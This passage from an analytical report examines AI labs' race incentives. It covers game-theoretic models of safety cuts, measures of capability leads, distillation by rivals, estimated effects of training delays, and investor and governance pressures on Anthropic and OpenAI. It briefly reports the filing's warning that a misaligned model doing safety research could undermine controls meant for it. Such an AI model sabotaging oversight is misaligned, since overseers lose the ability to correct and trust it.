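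A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, they keep full safety.

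With μ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. The formulas for better-informed teams give the rest of this table:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
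| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity and fewer teams reduce the danger in every case shown, though Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make things safer when each knows only its own capability and μ is high. More surprisingly, they found that information increases the danger. A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, or when it is leading and knows the runner-up is close. Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide when to gamble but not to reward a rival's restraint.

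Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if one team slows down alone, but the answer follows from their assumptions. Suppose two teams with full enmity both start at a safety level of one half, and one commits to complete safety while the other does not change its level. The careful team's chance of winning without a disaster falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, so the commitment is irrational, even though it lowers the overall chance of disaster from 50 to about 44 percent.

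The result changes if the rival learns of the commitment first and adjusts. The rival is likely to win, so it has more to lose from an accident, and its best safety level rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster drops to 12 percent. The careful team wins safely a third of the time, more often than it did by racing. No real company should plan around these exact figures, but they show that committing early and publicly can help a company when the same restraint kept private would not.

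### What makes restraint more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave a general rule for games like the two at the start of this section in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company's payoff is a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, the company should cooperate when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

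Five things therefore favour cooperation: more trust that the other will cooperate, a larger shared gain if both do, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller advantage from exploiting the other's restraint, and a worse result if nobody cooperates. In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction listed lowers the required trust from two-thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough until something brings the payoff from racing alone below the payoff from slowing together.

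Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, still attend to safety because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They also question how much being first is worth in AI, since followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

A smaller prize for the winner weakens the case for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models states rather than companies, finds that when the prize is smaller, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad for pausing to be rational. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect for three equal labs. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing capacity to devote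 to making models more capable.

In Gan's model, the prize is far from winner-take-all, since a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it only 55 percent of the time. That is still enough to make each lab spend half its capacity on capability research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan made early arrival half as decisive, labs spent only 8 percent of their capacity on capability research, and the risk fell to 49 percent. With two labs instead of three, the risk was 53 percent. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a published scenario and fitted the model so that labs would race at half capacity, so his results are better for comparing policies than for forecasting.

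Repeating the game can also make slowing rational, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company slows until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that breaks this pattern by racing gets 4 in that round and 2 in each later one, while a company that keeps slowing gets 3 a round. Slowing is at least as good if the chance of another round is 50 percent or more. But Askell and colleagues warned that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round. If AI models increasingly build their successors, racing once might decide the outcome of all later rounds.

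In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants did respond to each other in this way, basing their choices on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Reciprocity may therefore work best between companies that are roughly level, and a company that slows down, falls behind and then panics could become a danger itself.

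A company can test whether its rival will follow a short slowdown without giving up much. Suppose the assurance game lasts ten rounds, and each company earns 20 points in total if both race throughout. A slows for the first round and earns nothing. If B follows, A earns 4 points in each of the other nine rounds, or 36 in total. If B does not, A goes back to racing and earns 18. The trial is worth making if B is more than 11 percent likely to follow, far below the two-thirds that A needed when it could decide only once. This assumes that A can resume racing without lasting damage. A short slowdown also reduces risk less than a long one. When Gan limited a joint delay by all three labs to 12 months, the risk fell only to 47 percent, compared with 6 percent when they could delay as long as they liked.

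### If the careful company stops, do the careless set the pace?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is plausible, but whether it holds depends on quantities that Anthropic should be willing to estimate.

Let w be the chance that the careful company builds the decisive system first if it keeps racing, and w′ its chance if it slows. Let x be the risk of catastrophe if it gets there first by racing, x′ the risk if it gets there first after slowing, and y the risk if a rival does. If the rival's behaviour stays the same, slowing alone lowers the total risk when

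w(x − x′) > (w − w′)(y − x′)

The left side is the risk that slowing removes. The right side is the influence lost, which is the chance of leading that passes to the rival, multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival is. In the two-team example above, the careful team removed 25 percentage points of risk by slowing and added back about 19 by losing influence, so slowing benefited everyone else but not the team itself.

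Now suppose a company is already careful. If it races, it has a 50 percent chance of leading, and the risk of catastrophe if it leads is 10 percent. Slowing would cut that risk to 8 percent, while the risk if its rival leads is 30 percent. Slowing would lower the total risk by one percentage point if the company's chance of leading stayed the same. If that chance falls by ten points, the fall adds 2.2 points of risk and Anthropic's argument is correct, but if it falls by only two points, the fall adds 0.44 and the argument fails. The two effects cancel out when the chance of leading falls by about 4.5 points.

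The argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its rivals and would gain little safety from extra time. Companies that call for a slowdown have trouble claiming that extra time would help little, because they say that safety work cannot keep up at the present speed. If they are right, x − x′ is large. It is also easy for any company to flatter itself that it is the careful one. If they all act on that belief, they all race, although at most one of them can be the safest.

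Rivals may also change their behaviour. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of capacity, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is substantial, though only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. This does not refute Anthropic's argument, because Gan gave every lab the same safety effort, so the danger in the model does not depend on which lab leads. Gan also found that rivals speed up after a small cut by one lab if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they have at stake.

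A leader may have reason to stop even while a follower races on, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader already has a good chance of winning and fears catastrophe, while the follower sees a small chance of winning and fears catastrophe less. The follower's racing is dangerous, but the leader still does better by pausing than by racing too.

Anthropic also fears that a company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that delays its next model keeps its existing models, researchers and computing capacity, so this loss becomes serious only if it falls well behind. The same is true of the loss in its chance of leading. For a company with a lead of several months, a pause of a few weeks may leave w′ very close to w. In that case, slowing alone reduces the total risk even if its rivals are reckless.

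## Measure how much delay a company's lead allows

A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can delay for almost three months and still be in first place. Delays add up, so a six-week delay this winter and another in the spring use up as much of the lead as one twelve-week delay. The limit is the lead over the closest rival. An American developer might be half a year ahead of Chinese companies but only a few weeks ahead of another American one.

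A lead is hard to measure because any figure for how long the follower will take to catch up is a forecast. In practice, people look at how long the follower took to match something the leader did earlier, and assume catching up will take about as long this time.

### How far apart the companies are

Benchmarks allow the most systematic comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst can take a follower's latest score and look up when the leader first reached it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a comparison for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of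 these scores come from only a few tests.

American companies are much closer to each other. On the general index that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. How many months three points represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, puts the frontier at about 142 in January 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. That is a rise of 32 points in 22 months, or about one and a half a month. At that rate, Google was roughly two months behind in October.

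This is crude, but it agrees with Amodei, who wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Hassabis had estimated in January that Chinese models were about six months behind.

The figures jump whenever a company releases a model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Argon scored nine points more about six weeks later. When Fable 5.2 came out, Argon fell eight points behind the leader, which is more than five months of progress at the average pace, even though Google had not slowed down. A company that measures its lead just after its own release will therefore overestimate it.

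Release dates are easier to find than benchmark scores but even less reliable. Google gave Argon to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, so a lead measured from Argon's release changes by 13 days depending on which date is used. Release dates also cover only the models that customers can use. A company that is already using an unannounced model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may be further ahead than its release dates suggest.

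Estimates of China's gap with the US disagree the most. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. But the best Chinese model scored 47 in early December on the index of another benchmarking company, Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Fable 5.2, a gap of 28 percent.

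Much of this difference comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The same Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) defends the revision in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again. He thinks that what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on hard problems, and that older benchmarks hid a gap in that ability.

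These percentages can't be converted into months, because the last few points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones. A company that wants to keep racing also has a reason to quote whichever measure puts its rivals closest. If an executive says the company cannot spare six weeks, it is worth asking how long its lead is, over whom, and whether it uses the same measure when it tells customers how far ahead it is.

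### How followers catch up

A follower's progress comes partly from its own work and partly from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability this way. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training environments, help from American models and distillation.

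Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and tasks. The technique is standard, but there is a dispute over companies using it on a competitor's model without permission. SCSP describes "transfer stations", relay services that give Chinese users access to American models closed to them by hiding where requests come from. Not all of a relay's customers are distilling, but the relay makes it hard for the American company to tell which ones are.

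Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. It attributes 28.8 million of these to operators affiliated with Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 a day. These are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' activity, and nobody outside the company has verified them. But there is other evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output for training (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

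How much distillation contributes is harder to establish. By SCSP's approximate figures, the Chinese frontier was about 26 index points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and 9 points behind in November 2025. SCSP accepts that Chinese developers made real engineering gains, and that benchmark scores can't distinguish those gains from the effects of copying. Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, the company that came closest in January 2025.

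A slower leader also slows its followers, to the extent that they copy it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a slowdown by the whole American industry. Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from, and worse models and algorithms to steal. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer consider today's gap the wrong measure and ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

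A hypothetical example shows how much copying could matter. Suppose a follower is six months behind and progresses as fast as the leader, but would progress at half that speed without copying. If the leader stops and the follower can still copy, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader also blocks copying, catching up takes twelve months, so the leader could pause for twice as long as its measured lead suggests. Stopping without blocking copying helps less because the follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models until it catches up.

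The argument is weaker for one company acting alone. SCSP reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A developer that can switch that quickly can presumably switch to OpenAI's models just as quickly if Anthropic falls behind. One leader's slowdown therefore deprives copiers of new material only while its models are the best available. Amodei concedes a related point when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

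A lead that a rival can steal gives a company little time to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that uses a few weeks of its lead to improve security may therefore keep more of that lead than one that doesn't.

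Parrack also argues that the United States' real advantage is in computing capacity, which he estimates at about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the capacity of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equal models. At that speed, it could rebuild a three-month lead in a little over three months. This is some comfort to a company worried about China, but it does not help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, which also have enormous computing capacity.

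Rivals also lose time. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A competitor that chose to slow down over the same period may therefore not have fallen behind OpenAI.

### Why six weeks can amount to three days

A week's delay at one stage of a model's life does not make capabilities arrive a week later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the difference. Lifland (2026) published the group's results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on December 1, the day after Amodei's essay.

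Lifland looked at two kinds of delay: the six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic had just announced, and a set waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the waiting period and said that Anthropic would try 14 days voluntarily.

The group simulates how AI progress feeds back into AI research and estimates how much each restriction would delay two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

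A waiting period of 60 to 90 days postpones the earlier milestone by about two months and the later one by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period postpones them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

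All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are uncertain. The estimates for the 60 to 90 day period also assume, generously by his account, that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The 14-day estimates assume that the period stays in force throughout the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic has promised less. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company's waiting period is experimental and applies to each model that "advances the frontier". If Anthropic improved a model in many small steps, none of which counted as an advance, the period might cause very little delay.

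The difference between the two kinds of delay is plausible even if the exact numbers are wrong. A waiting period recurs with every model, so researchers always work with tools that are two weeks out of date. Because those tools help produce the next model, that model arrives later and is then held for two weeks too. The losses build up, which is probably why the later milestone slips by about twice as much as the earlier one.

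The pretraining delay happens once, and researchers continue their experiments during it and can improve the recipe for the postponed run. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing how the company used its computing capacity.

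Other restrictions would have much larger effects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing capacity from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. Its illustration assumes a company that initially uses 64 percent of its capacity for such research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a waiting period that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more over the long run, so elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine them.

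Amodei, by contrast, called a six-week delay "very substantial". He compared it with the few months that separate American companies, and by that standard he is right, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If the next model is released six weeks late, rivals have six more weeks to win over customers. Lifland was measuring the delay's effect on the date when AI becomes dangerous, and found almost none. So Anthropic may have made a large commercial sacrifice that gave the public very little extra time.

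If Lifland is roughly right, the delay also reduced Anthropic's lead in capability very little. That undermines Amodei's comparison if his fear is that a rival will build the most powerful AI first. It also undermines the claim that a company taking such a step alone would fall too far behind, because losing two or three days is very unlikely to make a laboratory lose first place.

A company can use a delay for more than postponing a milestone. In his September essay, Amodei said he aimed to slow capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining mainly to improve its security and the alignment of its model. The full six weeks are useful for that purpose, provided people do the work before the run begins.

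A deeper disagreement is whether any lead could provide enough time. In the blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead over China is far shorter. On his view, a company that used its whole lead carefully would still have far too little time, though it might use that time to help bring about something more durable.

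### Spending a three-month lead

Suppose a company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival neither slows down nor copies from it. The company could finish its next model but release it six weeks late, using it internally in the meantime. It could start pretraining the model six weeks late. Or it could adopt a waiting period of either 14 or 60 days for every improvement from January 2027. Lifland's medians give the following leads for these four options.

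| Step | Lead with the next product | Lead when AI automates AI research | Lead when AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Release six weeks late | 7 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Pretraining six weeks late | 7 weeks or a little more | Almost 13 weeks | Almost 13 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | 13 weeks | About 11 weeks | About 9 weeks |
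| 60-day waiting period | 13 weeks | About 4 weeks | None, about 2 weeks behind |

The release delay loses the company nearly half its lead with customers and does not postpone either milestone. It could still be the right demand if the worry is misuse, and it keeps the model's answers from anyone who would use them to train another model. The pretraining delay loses the company about as much in sales and sets research back by a few days.

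With a waiting period, the company can sell its next model on schedule but loses research time. A two-week wait leaves it comfortably ahead at both milestones. A sixty-day wait leaves it ahead when AI automates AI research, but by the later milestone the delay has grown to about three and a half months, more than the company's lead allows.

A waiting period applies to each model separately, so the company could begin with 60 days, check every few months how close its rival had come, and shorten the period if the lead fell below a month. These checks also protect the company if it measured its lead wrongly at the start. If the lead was actually 5 weeks rather than 13, keeping the 60-day period would put the company almost 4 weeks behind by the time AI automates AI research, while a 14-day period would leave it about 3 weeks ahead.

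## Count what investors and spending commitments demand

A company that is three months ahead can use that lead to slow down only if its funders allow it. Executives who blame commercial pressure seldom say who it comes from. Four groups could punish a slowdown: investors whose money the company still needs, computing suppliers it owes fixed payments, shareholders who can vote or sue, and employees paid partly in shares.

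### Investors whose money a company still needs

OpenAI depends most on new money. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion. OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, and investors were covering the difference. They could punish a slowdown by refusing to invest again, paying less for each share or attaching conditions.

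In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. An investor could tie money to a model launch in the same way.

Slow growth gives investors more leverage. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI countered that it was growing rapidly.

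In September, Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, which would have been another way to raise money (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how industry and governments could work together. Staying private makes it easier to slow down, because a listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter and its share price can react to every delay. But it also prolongs OpenAI's dependence on a small number of private investors.

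Altman may have had commercial reasons too. A prospectus would have detailed OpenAI's losses and settled how it counts sales made through partners. Axios reported in October that different ways of counting these sales explained a $20 billion gap between two estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Anthropic needs new investors much less. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing for a share sale, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Revenue had grown 45 percent from the previous quarter, which he considered slow by Anthropic's standards.

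Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its IPO at $83 each, and existing holders sold about 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total at $81.3 billion, the largest offering ever. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. In all, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before fees. This brought its funds to roughly $220 billion, so no investor can stop a short delay by refusing to put in more.

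### What two weeks cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion over the 13-week quarter, or about $0.84 billion a week. At that rate, it would lose about $1.7 billion during a two-week pause, but it would lose about as much if it kept training, since it pays for the same staff and most of the same chips either way. Customers would also keep paying for the models they already use. The loss could be a little smaller during a pause if OpenAI used the idle chips to serve customers.

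The cost comes later, when the next model arrives two weeks late. Suppose that model would immediately raise OpenAI's sales by 20 percent. Third-quarter sales averaged about $0.77 billion a week, so the company would miss out on $0.15 billion a week, or $0.31 billion in total, but it would also save the expense of serving the extra customers. Lost sales would reach $1.7 billion only if the model would have more than doubled revenue on the day of its release.

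This leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the pause and stay there. If OpenAI lost 1 percent of its sales for a year as a result, that would add $0.4 billion at the third-quarter rate. Nobody can know the actual loss in advance, because it depends on what rivals release during the pause and how easily customers can move. It could rise steeply in a long pause, once a competitor's model was plainly better.

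Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would cost about $1.6 billion, because its sales averaged about $1.3 billion a week and it would miss a 20 percent increase for six weeks. That is less than 1 percent of the cash it held after the offering.

### Payments that fall due whatever happens

Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers far more money than it has in the bank. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports $900.9 billion as of the final prospectus in November. The three totals may not count exactly the same things. The largest equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on much higher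 sales.

Some of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their own use fairly quickly. Mills reports Anthropic's warning that if it failed to meet certain obligations, one default could trigger others, lenders could demand early repayment, and the company could lose access to the computers it runs on. Suppliers could therefore punish Anthropic severely for missing payments, but starting a training run late is not in itself a missed payment.

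How long Anthropic could afford to slow down depends on when the payments are due. If they were spread evenly over five years, they would come to about $180 billion a year. With revenue staying at $67 billion a year, Anthropic would be short $113 billion a year before paying for anything besides computing, and its $220 billion would last just under two years. If the payments were spread over ten years, the money would last more than nine years.

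Real payments are unlikely to be this even, and a company whose models fell behind would probably lose sales rather than hold steady. The calculation is still useful because its results are so far from six weeks. Computing contracts make it dangerous for Anthropic to go years without growth, but they do not prevent it from delaying a model.

Alphabet and Meta mostly build for themselves. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion. The Next Web found that the building boom had pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, which means their operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for the building. But these sums cover each parent company as a whole. If Google DeepMind stopped a training run, Alphabet could still use the data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers, including other AI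 companies.

### Who can outvote or sue the people in charge

Ordinary shareholders cannot vote out the leadership of any of these four companies. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Zuckerberg's special shares outvote everyone else's at Meta, and the special shares of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, do the same at Alphabet. Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own. Hassabis answers to Alphabet's management, so his support for a pause means less than a promise from them would.

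According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board and may not directly hold its stock. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would not reduce this vote. They lose it only after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds the share.

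Mowshowitz doubts that the trust could insist on caution if the founders did not want it. He points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety. In practice, the founders decide whether to slow down, and they cannot claim that public investors would outvote them.

Shareholders can also sue. But Delaware law requires the directors of public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic to weigh shareholders' interests, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. A director who votes to delay a model for safety can cite those people's interests or the public purpose. If the decision was informed and disinterested, the courts will accept it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

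That protection also covers directors who decide to race. The law requires them to weigh the public benefit but lets them decide how much it counts, and members of the public cannot sue over that decision. Shareholders can, but in a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the end of November, fewer than 19,000 Anthropic shares were enough. A fund could afford that many, but it would not have an easy case, whether it objected to delay or to haste.

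Directors of ordinary corporations, such as Alphabet, also have a lot of freedom, because courts seldom overturn a business decision made in good faith. But these directors would normally have to defend a slowdown as good for shareholders in the long run, for instance because it prevented an accident. Public benefit status lets directors cite public safety as a reason in its own right, though it does not require them to act on it.

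### What Anthropic told investors before they bought

Anthropic's filing included more than 90 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic's models now do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it.

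The company also warned, according to EconoTimes, that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue growth, and that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who later complained about a delay would therefore have trouble claiming to have been misled.

Other parts of the filing support the opposite view of Anthropic. Mills notes that Anthropic admits its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that those models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will allow embedded evaluators but will not do the rest of "pacing the frontier" on its own. He says its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals otherwise. He also thinks Anthropic played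 down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

A company selling shares has a reason to sound commercially ambitious, but it can also be sued for hiding a material risk. The document's admission that safety may reduce revenue is therefore probably more reliable than its general tone. Neither the admission nor the tone commits Anthropic to any particular delay.

### Employees who hold shares

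If employees expect a slowdown to lower the value of their shares, they can leave for a rival that offers shares with better prospects, and the company loses the people it would need to catch up later. Employees have also shown that they can overturn a decision made by people with full legal authority.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt while he was gone. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board mattered too, and the dispute was not about a pause. Still, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and could not make its decision last, which suggests that formal control of a company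 does not settle who decides.

Employees can also punish racing. Many signed the July petition, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Amodei says many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. When only a few hundred people in the world can do a job, a reputation for caution can help a company hire them. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason for some restraint, though the evidence is Amodei's own account of his recruiting.

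Existing shareholders supplied only 2.4 percent of the shares in the main sale of Anthropic's public offering. Most of them therefore kept nearly all their shares, so a fall in the price would reduce their wealth.

### How the stock market took a delay

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its pauses cannot show how the stock market reacts. The clearest test came on November 30, when Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). That was their highest closing price since the listing, and the day's gain added about $190 billion to the company's value.

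This can't all be credited to the delay. The same report cites the view that safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, but also says that bargain hunters were probably buying, since the shares had fallen below the offer price the week before. The whole market also rose, with the Nasdaq gaining 1.45 percent. Reuters had reported that Anthropic found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12 percent. Investors may simply have been impressed by what Anthropic's models could do.

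Some of the news was also already public. The final prospectus, released before trading began on November 19, disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect it from theft. If this was the same delay, investors who read the prospectus had known about most of it for eleven days. The disclosure did not deter investors on the first day either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50, against the offer price of $83.

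The gain lasted at least into the following days. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) recorded an opening price of $106.65 on December 2 and $112.71 later that morning. If investors disliked the delay, other news far outweighed their dislike.

The evidence covers only a short delay, announced by a company with plenty of cash. Shareholders may have stayed calm because they expected, as Lifland did, that the delay would hardly slow Anthropic's research. Announcing a two-year halt to new model releases would test them much harder.

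### How much room the money leaves

Karpf argues that a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Amodei partly agrees, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some. Neither shows that the sacrifice is too large to make, and whether it is depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

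| Who could punish a slowdown | How | A six-week delay | Two years without a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | Refuse money, pay less or set conditions | A risk for OpenAI if it is raising money at the time, but small for Anthropic | OpenAI might run out of money |
| Computing suppliers | Enforce payments and declare a default | No default unless the company misses a payment | A serious danger if sales stop growing |
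| Shareholders | Sell their shares or sue | Anthropic's price rose | The price could fall far, but the founders would keep their votes |
| Employees | Leave for a rival | Few would have reason to | Many might leave |

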